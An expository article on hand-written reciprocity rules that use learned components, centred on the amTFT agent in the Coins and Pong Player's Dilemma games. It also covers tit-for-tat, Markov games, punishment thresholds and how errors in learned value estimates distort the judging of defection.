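# Learned components inside hand-written reciprocity rules

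## Tit-for-tat and the parts a richer environment adds

A reciprocity rule makes an agent's cooperation depend on how its partner has behaved. The best-known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Since 2017 researchers have built artificial agents that follow rules almost as short in small video games, where a player steers around a board or hits a ball and no button means "cooperate". A person writes the rule, but neural networks, which are formulas with many numbers that training adjusts automatically, determine what counts as cooperating, cheating and punishing. Someone who reads only the rule therefore may not know which actions the agent will treat as cheating or how it will punish them.

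A reader who knows the tit-for-tat rule knows everything about an agent that follows it in the original setting. This is true because of the setting as much as the rule.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by cheating, though all do better if all cooperate. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or to defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used these payoffs:

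| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | you 0, partner 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects), yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Game theorists write the four payoffs as T (the temptation to defect), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition prevents the players from escaping the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other.

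Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, because the game may stop or because players prefer their points sooner. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a player who always cooperates collects 3 + 3(0.9) + 3(0.9)² + …, which comes to 30. A player who always defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 14, and one who alternates between the two gets 26.3. With these payoffs, always cooperating does at least as well as either alternative only if each round counts at least two thirds as much as the one before.

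Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of this repeated game. Fourteen entered, and tit-for-tat, the simplest of them, won. It won again against about sixty rivals in a second tournament, whose entrants knew the result of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. Tit-for-tat is nice, meaning it never defects first, which avoids needless conflict. It is provokable, so it defects in the next round after a partner defects. It is forgiving, so it cooperates again as soon as the partner does. And it is clear, so a partner can work out the pattern within a few rounds and learn that cooperating is the best reply. Some of the cleverer entries were so complicated that they looked random, and a partner that sees no response to its own behaviour has no reason to cooperate.

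Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980s code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63 per cent of the replays, but it fell out of the top ten when they flipped each intended move with a probability of 1 per cent. Tit-for-tat cannot distinguish an accidental defection from a deliberate one, so when two players use it, a single slip leads to a long exchange of retaliation as each answers the other's last defection.

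### Who supplies the labels

The restored code also shows that tit-for-tat does not have to classify its partner's behaviour. Every program in the tournament received six inputs, including the partner's previous move, already coded as 0 for cooperate or 1 for defect. The working part of tit-for-tat is a single assignment that copies this number to the output. The tournament software labelled the moves, and it could do so without error because the rules of the game allowed only two moves and named both.

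Outside a tournament, somebody has to establish what the partner did. Axelrod's example was nuclear arms control, where the difficulty of telling an underground explosion from an earthquake had long held up a ban on all tests. In a shorter chapter of the same title, he added that cooperation is more stable the faster each side can detect the other's choice. Game theorists distinguish perfect monitoring, where every player sees every move, from imperfect monitoring, where players see only a noisy signal of it. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a punishment rule under imperfect monitoring must sometimes punish an innocent partner, and its designer has to weigh deterrence against that harm. Tit-for-tat's famous results come from games with perfect monitoring. The agents with neural networks face something closer to imperfect monitoring, even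 when they see the whole board, because seeing a move does not reveal whether it was a defection.

### Games with states

The richer setting is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has a set of states (such as the possible arrangements of a board), a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted, and a reward for each player that depends on the state and the actions. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with only one state.

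A policy maps what a player observes to the probabilities of its actions. A value function estimates how much reward a player can expect from a given state onward, if both players follow given policies:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and δ, a number below 1, shrinks the later ones. A Q function is slightly more specific, giving the expected reward from taking a particular action in state s now and following the policies afterwards.

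In a small example from Garrido-Merchán, an agent walks along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8, entering the last cell earns 1 point, and δ is 0.9. If the agent always walks towards the goal, the middle cell has a value of about 0.98 and the first cell about 0.86. Stepping backwards from the middle cell and walking forwards from then on has a Q value of about 0.79. The gap between 0.98 and 0.79 is the expected discounted reward lost by one wrong step. Agents that reciprocate in Markov games make heavy use of such gaps, but they compute them for the partner's rewards. A move that earns the partner more than the cooperative move would have done looks like cheating.

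A table can hold three cells, but larger games have too many states for one, so designers use function approximation. A neural network takes the state as input and outputs a value estimate or a set of action probabilities, without anyone having to list the states. The network generalises from the states used in training to similar ones, but how well it does so has to be tested.

Such networks are usually trained for two-player games by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against a copy of itself or another learner of the same kind. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) ran self-play twice on each of their games. The selfish version, in which each learner received its own points, produced policies that cheat. The cooperative version gave each learner the sum of both players' points and produced policies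 that cooperate with anyone, including cheats.

### Coins and the Pong Player's Dilemma

Lerer and Peysakhovich used two games that recur throughout the later work. In Coins, two players, each with a colour, move around a 5-by-5 board. From time to time a coin in one of the two colours appears, and a player collects it by moving onto its square. Any coin earns the collector 1 point, but if it has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The pair's total therefore rises by 1 when a player collects a coin of their own colour and falls by 1 otherwise. If both players collect every coin they can and each gets about half, the gains and losses roughly cancel.

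The Pong Player's Dilemma is the Atari game Pong, except that the player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2. Each goal lowers the pair's combined score by 1, so the players do best jointly when neither scores. They learn only from the pixels on the screen. Agents trained to cooperate learned to hit the ball gently back and forth.

Matching the trained policies against each other, 1,000 games to a pairing, gave these average totals for one player, set beside the payoffs of a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

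| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Coins | Pong Player's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats a cooperator (T) | 5 | 109 | 13 |
| Both cooperate (R) | 3 | 68 | −1 |
| Both cheat (P) | 1 | 2 | −7 |
| Cooperates with a cheat (S) | 0 | −56 | −26 |

All three columns satisfy T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Both video games therefore contain a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the choice is between whole ways of playing rather than individual moves. The actions in Coins are up, down, left and right. A step to the left can take a player onto its own coin, the partner's coin or an empty square, and a step towards the partner's coin from three squares away may be the start of an attempt to take it or the shortest way to somewhere else. One could label only the final step onto the partner's coin "defect", since a person who knows the rules can recognise it. Pong has no such step, because moving the paddle changes the angle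 of the ball, and a point follows many frames later, if the partner misses.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two disjoint sets of policies, one said to implement cooperation and the other defection, whose long-run payoffs against each other satisfy the inequalities of a social dilemma in at least some states. The central idea, quoted in *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), is that cooperativeness is "a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions". The 2017 paper adds that cooperativeness usually comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a measure, such as how aggressively a policy plays, and two cut-offs. Policies below the first count as cooperation, policies above the second as defection, and those in between as neither. *Fairness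 over Equality* (2026) still uses two disjoint sets.

This is awkward for a reciprocating agent, which sees only its partner's moves and has to infer from a series of them what sort of policy produced them. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that a player's cooperativeness can vary over time, and that a partner may notice a long plan while it is still under way and react to it. The agent also needs a memory. The current board in Coins doesn't show who stole what ten moves ago, and Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that no policy can sustain cooperation in either game without some record of the past. A network can learn to keep that record, or the designer can write it in as a running total.

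### The form of a norm

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give a general form that covers both tit-for-tat and its descendants. A norm, in their Definition 3.1, has three parts for each player: normative policies, which comply with the norm; a rule p for judging whether a deviation has happened; and punishment policies. The judging rule takes in the player's whole history of observations, h, and returns True or False. A player conforms to the norm if it acts as follows:

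- when p(h) = False, it plays a normative policy;
- when p(h) = True, it plays a punishment policy.

Tit-for-tat fills the three places with almost nothing. A reciprocating agent for Coins needs a good deal more:

| Part of the norm | Tit-for-tat | An agent for Coins |
|---|---|---|
| Normative policy | the move "cooperate" | a network trained to collect only its own coins |
| Judge | is the partner's last move a 1? | an estimate of what the partner gained by its recent moves |
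| Punishment policy | the move "defect" | a network trained to take every coin |

The designer usually writes the reciprocity rule by hand and trains the components it uses. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), for example, has two trained policies and a hand-written condition for switching between them.

The form by itself constrains an agent very little. Any function from histories to True or False can serve as the judge, including a bad one. The "punishment" can be the same action the norm already prescribes. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players profit only by choosing the same option. One possible norm there is to always choose option B and to respond to any deviation by choosing B again. The form also leaves open which joint behaviour should count as normative, and designers with different ideas of fairness may disagree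 about that.

### Written rules and learned reciprocity

Legibility is the degree to which a reader of an agent's rule can predict what the agent will do and explain why. Tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma is fully legible, because a reader who knows the partner's moves can write down every reply and the reason for it. An agent like amTFT playing Coins is less legible. With its written rule and a recording of a game, a reader can predict that punishment will follow once the judge has found enough cheating, but not when it will start or which squares the agent will then head for, because those depend on the networks. Axelrod's clarity is a related virtue, but it concerns how well the partner can understand the agent from its behaviour alone. An agent could be clear to its partners and opaque to a reader of its rule, or the reverse.

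A designer could also write no rule and leave reciprocity entirely to training. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried this in about the easiest case available, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players remember one round and start as if both had just cooperated. The learners could have found tit-for-tat, but they reliably settled on cooperation only when the payoffs made cooperating the best move in every round, which meant the game was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual defection is also a stable outcome, and it is simpler for learners to reach.

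That result counts against plain self-play more than against learning in general. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the tournament to 272 strategies, eleven of the top sixteen were products of training, and they cooperated well with one another while apparently exploiting the weaker entries. Training can evidently find good conditional strategies, but it doesn't produce a readable rule, because the judgement, the switch and the punishment are all encoded together in the learned parameters. An engineered agent keeps the switching condition, the threshold and the counters outside its networks, so a person can read and change them, and an investigator can test each network on the one job the rule gives it.

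## An approximate tit-for-tat agent, line by line

The clearest example of a hand-written reciprocity rule with neural networks inside it is amTFT, which Lerer and Peysakhovich built in 2017 to extend tit-for-tat to games such as Coins. They describe their agents as acting in ways "that are simple to understand", and the rule is short. The agent cooperates and keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by cheating. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes for a while and then goes back to cooperating. But it relies on trained networks to calculate both the partner's gain and the length of the punishment.

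### Two training runs, four policies

The networks come from the two self-play runs described earlier. In one run, each player is trained on its own reward, and in the other, both are trained on the summed reward. Each run produces a policy for each side of the game, which gives four policies in total. If the agent is player 1 and its partner is player 2, C₁ and C₂ are the cooperative policies for the two sides, and D₁ and D₂ are the selfish ones. In a symmetric game, one network can serve both sides.

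The agent acts only by C₁ and D₁. For its calculations, it also needs C₂ as the standard for measuring the partner and D₂ to represent the partner's likely behaviour under punishment, though the real partner may behave nothing like either.

None of the four policies reciprocates. The agent's behaviour becomes conditional only when the written rule switches between them.

Training on the summed reward does not guarantee a policy that maximises the sum. Stastny and colleagues, who rebuilt amTFT in 2021, met this problem in a game with a single state and two actions. The players earned 4 and 1 if both chose the first option, 2 each if both chose the second, and nothing if they chose differently. The first option gives the larger sum, yet some training runs on the summed reward settled on the second. The researchers discarded those policies. This selection changed what "cooperate" meant for the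 finished agent, but it does not appear in the rule.

### The debit

On each turn the agent estimates how much the partner gained by doing what it did instead of what C₂ recommends. This is the debit:

d = Q₂(s, a₂) − Q₂(s, C₂(s))

Here s is the current state, a₂ is the partner's actual action, and C₂(s) is the partner's action under the cooperative policy. Q₂ is the partner's expected future reward if it takes the given action now, player 1 cooperates, and both players follow their cooperative policies from then on.

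The formula compares consequences, so a partner does not incur a debit merely by acting differently from C₂. If two routes to a coin are equally short, both have the same Q value and the debit is zero whichever the partner takes. This matters in a game with many harmless ways to cooperate, because an agent that compared actions directly would record a debit every time its partner took the other route.

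The debit measures the partner's gain and leaves out the agent's loss. In Coins, when the partner takes the agent's coin, the debit includes the partner's gain of 1 but not the agent's loss of 2. A partner that did damage without profiting from it would add nothing to the debit, and amTFT would go on cooperating with it. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice, training a network to pick out the partner's actions that most reduce the agent's own reward. That agent would react to spite, but it would overlook a partner that gained without reducing the agent's reward.

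A designer can train another network to estimate the two Q values, which adds that network's own errors, or have the agent estimate them by simulation. Lerer and Peysakhovich used rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game. The agent plays the game forward from the current state many times with the partner's actual action as the first move, then does the same with the recommended action. In both sets, the simulated players follow the cooperative policies after the first move. The estimated debit is the difference between the partner's average totals in the two sets.

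To run rollouts during play, the agent needs a working copy of the game and the partner's reward function. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that amTFT must know the other player's rewards in both training and deployment. In a video game, the designer can supply them. A negotiating program would have to find out what the other side wants, and the other side may have reasons to hide it.

Rollout length also matters. In the 2021 version, long rollouts made the debit vary so much that the agent detected defections that had not happened. Stastny and colleagues therefore dropped rollouts from this step and compared only the immediate rewards of the actual and the cooperative action. This works in Coins, where a thief is rewarded as soon as it steps onto the coin. In the Pong Player's Dilemma it would miss nearly all defections, because an aggressive shot earns its point many frames later.

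### The rule

The agent stores W, the running total of debits, and b, the number of turns of punishment remaining. The designer sets a threshold T (not the temptation payoff, which is also written T) and a multiplier α in advance. The table lists the algorithm's steps in order.

| Step | Written by hand | Trained, or computed from trained parts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game, load C₁, C₂, D₁ and D₂ | – | all four policies (trained) |
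| Before the game, set T and α | both numbers | – |
| Start with W = 0 and b = 0 | the whole step | – |
| Each turn, find the debit d | the formula | the value of d (computed with C₁ and C₂) |
| If b = 0, act by C₁ and add d to W | the condition and the addition | the action (trained) |
| If b > 0, act by D₁ and lower b by 1 | the condition and the countdown | the action (trained) |
| If W > T, set b to k | the comparison, and the requirement that k must meet | the value of k (computed with all four policies) |
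| After setting b, return W to 0 | the whole step | – |

The written rule only selects which network to use, C₁ or D₁, and that network outputs each step up, down, left or right. The simulator and the partner's reward function are neither hand-written nor learned, since the designer takes them from the game.

The punishment length k is the smallest whole number of turns that satisfies this condition:

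V₂(cooperation throughout) − V₂(k turns of punishment, then cooperation) > αW

Both values are the partner's expected future rewards from the current state. For the second, both players follow their selfish policies for k turns and then resume cooperating. The agent can estimate both by rollouts, as it does the debit. With α above 1, the partner should lose more from the punishment than it gained by cheating.

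Lerer and Peysakhovich print this condition with the sign reversed relative to their own proof. The version above follows the proof, and anyone implementing the agent from the paper has to make the same correction. The last lines of their algorithm are also inconsistent, multiplying α by W in one place and by T in another. The difference is small when W has only just passed T, but it becomes serious if the partner can make a large gain in one move, because a punishment based on αT stays the same size however much the partner took. With T = 1.5 and α = 2, for example, a partner that gained 10 in one move would lose only slightly more than 3. Multiplying α by W avoids this problem.

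### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose T = 1.5 and α = 2, the partner gains 1 from each coin it steals, and each turn of punishment lowers its reward by 0.1 compared with mutual cooperation. Suppose later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

The partner steals a coin, and W rises from 0 to 1. This is below 1.5, so the agent goes on cooperating. Some turns later the partner steals another coin, and W reaches 2. The agent now has to make the partner lose more than αW, which is 2 × 2 = 4. Forty turns of punishment would make the partner lose exactly 4, so k is 41. The agent sets W back to 0, plays its selfish policy for 41 turns and then cooperates again. If the agent used αT instead of αW, the partner would have to lose more than 3, and the punishment would last 31 turns.

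Small changes in the estimates can greatly change the punishment. If the agent put the gain from each coin at 0.7, W would be 1.4 after two thefts and it would not punish. If it got the gains right but put the loss from a punished turn at 0.05, the punishment would last 81 turns instead of 41. T, α and the partner's behaviour are the same in all these cases.

After the first theft, the partner could also behave perfectly for the rest of the game and keep its extra point. Lowering T prevents this, but then a smaller error in the debits can trigger a punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich give no values for T or α, so readers cannot work out how much cheating their agents tolerate.

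Discounting can make the necessary punishment much longer, or make every punishment too weak. If each turn counts for 98 per cent as much as the one before, a loss of 0.1 per turn takes 80 turns to add up to more than 4. At 96 per cent, the discount Stastny and colleagues used, the total never exceeds 2.5, so no value of k meets the condition. A rule of this kind works only if the partner gives enough weight to future turns and the selfish policy reduces the partner's payoff enough.

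### Theorem 1

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that player 2 gains nothing by cheating against an ideal version of the agent. By their Theorem 1, player 2 gets the highest payoff by following C₂ while the agent is cooperating and D₂ while the agent is punishing. Two players who begin by cooperating therefore cooperate forever, and two who begin in a punishment phase eventually leave it.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

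- The agent has the exact cooperative and selfish policies and the exact Q functions.
- There is no noise, so the agent never mistakes a cooperative action for a defection.
- Cooperative policies are exchangeable. If two pairs of policies each maximise the summed reward, player 1's half of one pair and player 2's half of the other also maximise it.
- The punishing policy is dominant in a particular sense: while the agent plays D₁, the partner can do no better than play D₂.

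The proof begins by holding the agent's behaviour fixed. The agent then becomes part of its partner's environment and responds in a known way, so the partner faces a single-agent decision problem. The state consists of the position on the board, the agent's phase and the number of punishment turns left. Garrido-Merchán works through the smallest case, in which the opponent plays ordinary tit-for-tat. That problem has two states, because only the opponent's next move matters, which is always the same as the player's last move.

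In a decision problem of this kind, with discounted rewards, a plan is optimal if the player cannot gain by departing from it once and then returning to it. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, which gives the two-thirds threshold stated earlier. Garrido-Merchán shows that a player who answers one defection by defecting forever can sustain cooperation at a discount factor as low as one half, because the punishment is larger. An amTFT agent calculates how long the punishment must last.

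The same check works for amTFT's partner. Suppose the agent is cooperating and the partner departs from C₂ for one turn. The partner gains the debit d, then loses more than αd during the punishment that follows. If α is large enough to offset the one-turn delay in punishment, the partner ends up worse off. Now suppose the agent is punishing. The partner's actions don't affect the countdown, and D₂ is already its best reply by the dominance assumption. Neither departure benefits the partner, so it should follow the plan.

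This argument holds only if every gain, however small, brings a punishment. A threshold above zero lets some small gains go unpunished, as the free coin in the worked example shows. A practical agent gives up part of the guarantee to tolerate errors in its own estimates.

### Which assumptions training only approximates

Training does not produce exact policies or values in any game of interest. It can fail even when the right answer is obvious, as in the one-state game where summed-reward training settled on the smaller sum. Rollouts add noise, even in a deterministic, fully observed game. The agent averages a limited number of simulated games in which the policies choose some actions at random, so its debits scatter around the true value.

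Dominance is harder to check. Selfish self-play trains D₁ and D₂ against each other, which gives some reason to think each is a decent reply to the other, but there may be a better reply that the learners never found. A partner that found one would lose less from each punished turn than the agent had calculated, so the punishment might be too short to deter it.

Exchangeability depends on the game, and better training cannot create it. Stastny and colleagues describe a game in which both players earn 1 if they choose the same option and 0 if they choose differently. "Always choose the first" and "always choose the second" are both perfectly cooperative conventions, but players who follow different ones earn nothing. Such clashes are less likely in Coins, because a coin's colour determines who should take it. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, separately trained agents usually still cooperated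 in Coins.

They then made fairness harder to judge by putting two coins on the board at once. The players must step onto one of them together, and it benefits one player more than the other. A single player can take the other coin alone. The summed reward is highest if the players always take the joint coin. Under a standard that also gives weight to equality, the disadvantaged player may sometimes take the solo coin. On a scale where 0 is failed cooperation and 1 is the best result under either standard, two separately trained amTFT agents that both aimed for the highest sum scored 0.82. When one aimed for the highest sum and the other also gave weight to equality, the score fell as low as 0.12.

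Stastny and colleagues observed that amTFT punished some of the other player's moves as defections even though that player was following its own impartial standard. The exchangeability assumption in Theorem 1, which concerns policies that maximise the same sum, does not cover this case. A difference in standards is the more worrying case in practice, because two designers who never consult each other may well choose different ones. Their agents could use the same written rule, with the same T and α, and still punish each other.

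### The tournament in Coins

To test the approximate agent, Lerer and Peysakhovich ran the training for Coins 100 times and played 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. They compared the strategies on three measures. The self-match score is what a strategy earns against another player using the same strategy. Safety is what it earns against a pure defector, minus what a defector earns against another defector. The incentive to cooperate is what a pure cooperator earns against the strategy, minus what a pure defector earns against it.

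| Coins | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperator | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Pure defector | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | +33 |

The pure strategies' figures follow from the Coins payoffs given earlier. The cooperator's safety, for example, is −56 − 2 = −58.

Two amTFT agents earn nearly as much together as two unconditional cooperators. By Theorem 1, they should earn exactly as much, because an ideal agent never punishes an ideal partner. False alarms are the most likely reason for the 5-point gap, though the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

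Against a defector, amTFT earns about −14 on average, while a pure cooperator earns −56. It still loses something because it starts by cooperating, waits for W to pass the threshold before punishing, and offers cooperation again after every punishment, which always loses reward when the partner never reforms.

The incentive is the most impressive of the three results. A partner earns 41 points more by cheating a pure cooperator than by cooperating with it, but against amTFT it earns 33 points more by cooperating. However, the measure compares only pure cooperation with pure defection, and the tournament did not include a partner that stole as much as it could while keeping W under the threshold.

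The evidence from the Pong Player's Dilemma is less clear, partly because of errors in the paper. The captions of the two appendix tables, which hold the full payoffs for Coins and Pong, are swapped. Every goal in Pong lowers the players' combined score, so the table in which two cooperators earn 68 each cannot describe Pong. A second discrepancy is harder to resolve. The main text reports that amTFT has a safety of −1 and an incentive to cooperate of 2.5 in Pong, but the payoffs in the appendix give −4 and 0.

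Either pair of figures is far better than a pure cooperator's, which work out to −19 and −14. The choice between them still matters, because an incentive of 0 would mean that a partner in Pong did as well by cheating amTFT as by cooperating with it. The agent would then protect itself but give its partner no reason to cooperate, and giving that reason is half the purpose of tit-for-tat. Of the two games, only Coins has published numbers that consistently support all three of the agent's intended virtues.

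### Training a new partner against amTFT

In the tournament, amTFT played against partners whose behaviour was already fixed. Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired it with a new agent that was still learning, and in Coins this agent learned to cooperate.

Selfish learners that trained against each other in the same game had learned to cheat. The difference here was the partner, which followed one fixed rule and punished cheating. This is also a closer test of Theorem 1 than the tournament, because the learner could search for any reply, including a mixture of cooperation and theft. But it tests only what one learning method found, and a stronger learner, or one that started with knowledge of T, might find a profitable pattern that this one missed. The same experiment failed in Pong.

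The learner can learn not to cheat only if punishment follows cheating closely enough for training to connect the two, which depends on the debit. If the agent's estimates were unrelated to what the partner had done, punishment would be random, and the learner would have no reason to stop stealing even if the written rule were sensible.

Tang and colleagues tested something similar in Coins, using a different agent that also combines a learned judge with a written punishment formula. The judge assigns a probability to each action the partner could have taken, with higher values for more harmful actions. The partner is not fined if its actual action scores 1/n or less, where n is the number of possible actions. Above that, the fine grows with the score, up to 1.1 points, and the punisher loses the same amount. Another written rule makes punishment less frequent when earlier punishments have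 failed to reduce defections. The fines are deducted from the agents' rewards during training, so this agent doesn't need a trained punishing policy like D₁.

With every part in place, the agents' collective reward in Coins was 24.628. It was almost the same, 24.617, without the rule that adjusts how often the agents punish. Without the learned judge, the network that identifies which actions to punish, it was 0.010, so the rest of the written formula was of no use to the agents on its own.

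## Learned value functions that measure defection

amTFT computes a debit by subtracting the value of the recommended move from the value of the move its partner actually made. The cooperative policies make the recommended move all the time, so training provides plenty of evidence about its value. But the value of the actual move matters most when the partner has just done something a cooperator never does, and ordinary training provides almost no evidence about such moves.

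Two policies that learn Coins for the summed reward soon stop taking each other's coins, so their later training games contain no thefts. A Q network still outputs a value for every move, including one that steals a coin, but no recent example has corrected the value for stealing. Suppose a theft is worth 1 point to the partner but the network estimates 0.2. With the threshold of 1.5 from the earlier example, the agent would punish after the eighth theft instead of the second. If the estimate were slightly below zero, each theft would count in the partner's favour and the agent would never punish it.

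### Values for moves that cooperators never make

Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge the problem in a footnote and an appendix. A learned Q function has some bias, which accumulates because the agent keeps adding debits to one total. Ordinary training also leaves the function inaccurate for thefts, because the cooperative policies never steal. Thefts are therefore off-distribution, meaning rare or absent in the network's training data.

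Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, have studied the same difficulty at length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a value function in this setting must make counterfactual estimates of what would happen if the agent took actions that may not appear in the record. The network may overestimate the value of such an action because the data contain too little to correct it. The usual training method makes this worse because it assumes that the agent will take the highest-valued action at the next step, so it tends to select the overestimates and pass them back to earlier positions.

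The Q function in amTFT avoids the second half of this problem because both players follow fixed cooperative policies after the partner's first move, so training need not search for the highest value. The first move is still unsupported. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) gives an idea of how wrong a network can be about unsupported moves. In standard benchmark datasets, the recorded actions had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum, while the actions with the highest learned values were almost always at the very edge of the permitted range. The parallel is loose, since Coins has four moves and no such range. But a partner that learns by trial and error also searches, and it will keep the moves that benefit it and go unpunished, which are the ones whose gains the network underestimates.

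Lerer and Peysakhovich addressed the problem by adding a second stage of training, in which the games mixed cooperative, selfish and random behaviour. The selfish play included thefts, and the random play included moves that neither trained policy would choose. The resulting Q function was good enough to maintain cooperation, though "not as efficient as rollouts". The tournament scores for amTFT come from the version with rollouts, so they do not show how well an agent performs when it judges defection with a learned Q function.

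The repair also moves a decision into the training data, because someone has to choose the mixture of partner behaviours. A partner unlike any in the mixture is again off-distribution. The second stage doesn't change the written rule, so a reader can't see the choice of mixture or its gaps from the rule alone.

### Small errors over a long game

Better coverage doesn't remove the other source of error. Most Q networks learn by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate at one step towards the reward received plus the network's own estimate at the next step. An error in the later estimate therefore passes into the earlier one. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, work out what this does along a fixed sequence of H steps with a known value at the end. Write m for the mismatch at a step, meaning the estimate there minus the reward and the next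 estimate. Then

error in the value at step t = mₜ + mₜ₊₁ + … + m_{H−1}

This is exact at any point in training. But the training loss measures only the size of the individual mismatches, so a small loss does not guarantee accurate values. If the mismatches are random with mean zero and a typical size of 0.01, they add up over 100 steps to a typical error of 0.1. If they all have the same sign, the error is 1, which is the entire gain from a theft in Coins.

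Xu and colleagues checked this on a "combination lock", a row of states in which the correct action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The true values are known exactly. With clean data, the error of one-step temporal-difference learning grew about a thousandfold as the row lengthened from 512 states to 4,096. By the calculations above, a row eight times as long should multiply the error by less than three if the mismatches are random, and by eight if they all have the same size and sign, so the mismatches themselves must have grown too.

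Larger networks may not help much. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on difficult simulated robotics tasks with up to a billion recorded steps. Networks up to 35 times larger improved the results on some tasks but did not master them, and the hardest tasks remained unsolved. Shortening the chain of estimates worked better, for instance by adding up the actual rewards of several steps before relying on the network. However, the recorded steps may include bad actions, whose poor results then enter the estimate. Xu and colleagues therefore extend a training target only through recorded actions that the network rates at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. On the lock, this kept the error below that of both simpler methods at every length, although the check on each action depends on the network's own ranking.

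The judge's task is easier than these experiments suggest, for two reasons. First, discounting limits the accumulation of errors to roughly 1/(1 − δ) steps, which is 25 steps at the discount factor of 0.96 that Stastny and colleagues used. Second, a debit is the difference between two values in the same position, so if the network overrates the whole position by 0.5, the error appears in both values and cancels. Errors specific to the partner's move don't cancel, which brings back the problem of the missing thefts.

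### What the errors cost in the threshold

The designer can allow for errors in the Q estimates by raising the threshold T. If every estimate is within e of the truth, a debit, which subtracts one estimate from another, is wrong by at most 2e, when one is e too high and the other e too low. If the partner makes exactly the recommended move, the two estimates are the same number and the debit is zero, however bad the network is. Errors therefore enter only when the partner departs from the recommendation, and after n departures the total W is wrong by at most 2en.

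Take an innocent partner whose departures were all harmless, such as choosing the other of two equally short routes. Its true total is 0, but the agent may have recorded as much as 2en. To be sure of never punishing such a partner, the designer needs

T ≥ 2en

If a partner has actually gained G, errors in the other direction may lead the agent to record only G − 2en. The agent punishes when the recorded gain exceeds T, so if T is 2en, the partner can gain up to 4en without being punished.

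With e = 0.01 and n = 100, the threshold has to be at least 2, and a partner may gain 4, or four stolen coins, without being punished. If e is 0.1, the threshold has to be at least 20, and the unpunished gain may be 40. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament, a player that always cheated gained only 41 points by cheating a cooperator. With e = 0.1, then, a threshold that ruled out false punishment over 100 departures could let a partner keep nearly all the gains from cheating.

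These are worst cases, in which every error points the same way. If e = 0.01 and each estimate is instead equally likely to fall anywhere within its margin, independently of the others, the errors mostly cancel, and the total after 100 departures has a standard deviation of about 0.08. A threshold of 0.25 would then seldom produce a false alarm, whereas the worst case required a threshold of 2. Whether the errors share a direction therefore matters at least as much as their size, and training a network does not ensure that its errors will cancel. The network returns the same wrong value whenever the same position comes up, so a partner that has found one undervalued theft can repeat it.

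A cooperative partner may also depart from the recommendation surprisingly often. If C₂ picks at random between equally good routes, even an exact copy of C₂ will often take a different route from the one the agent sampled as its recommendation, and each departure raises n by one. Because the possible error keeps growing, no fixed threshold is safe for a game of unlimited length unless the total is reset or decays over time.

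The same error also affects the length of the punishment. In the earlier example, with α = 2 and a loss to the partner of 0.1 per punished turn, a total that is 2 too high raises the required loss by 4, which adds 40 undeserved turns of punishment.

### Rollouts in place of a learned value

Rollouts avoid the chain of estimates because the agent simulates one set of games from the partner's actual move and another from the recommended move, then counts the rewards. Thefts are no harder to evaluate than other moves, even if the policies never stole a coin in training, because the simulator applies the rules of the game to every coin.

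Estimating debits from rollouts adds noise and requires more computation. Suppose the partner's total varies from one simulated game to the next with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 games in each set, the typical error is 0.1 for each average and about 0.14 for the debit, which is the difference between two averages. For the sum of 100 such debits, it is about 1.4, nearly as large as the threshold of 1.5 in the earlier example. If each simulated game lasts 50 turns, the agent also has to play 10,000 simulated turns to judge one real move. Shorter rollouts take less computation and are less noisy, but they miss any consequence that arrives after they stop.

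Still, this noise is easier to deal with than a network's bias. A designer can halve it by running four times as many simulations, and it isn't skewed towards any particular theft.

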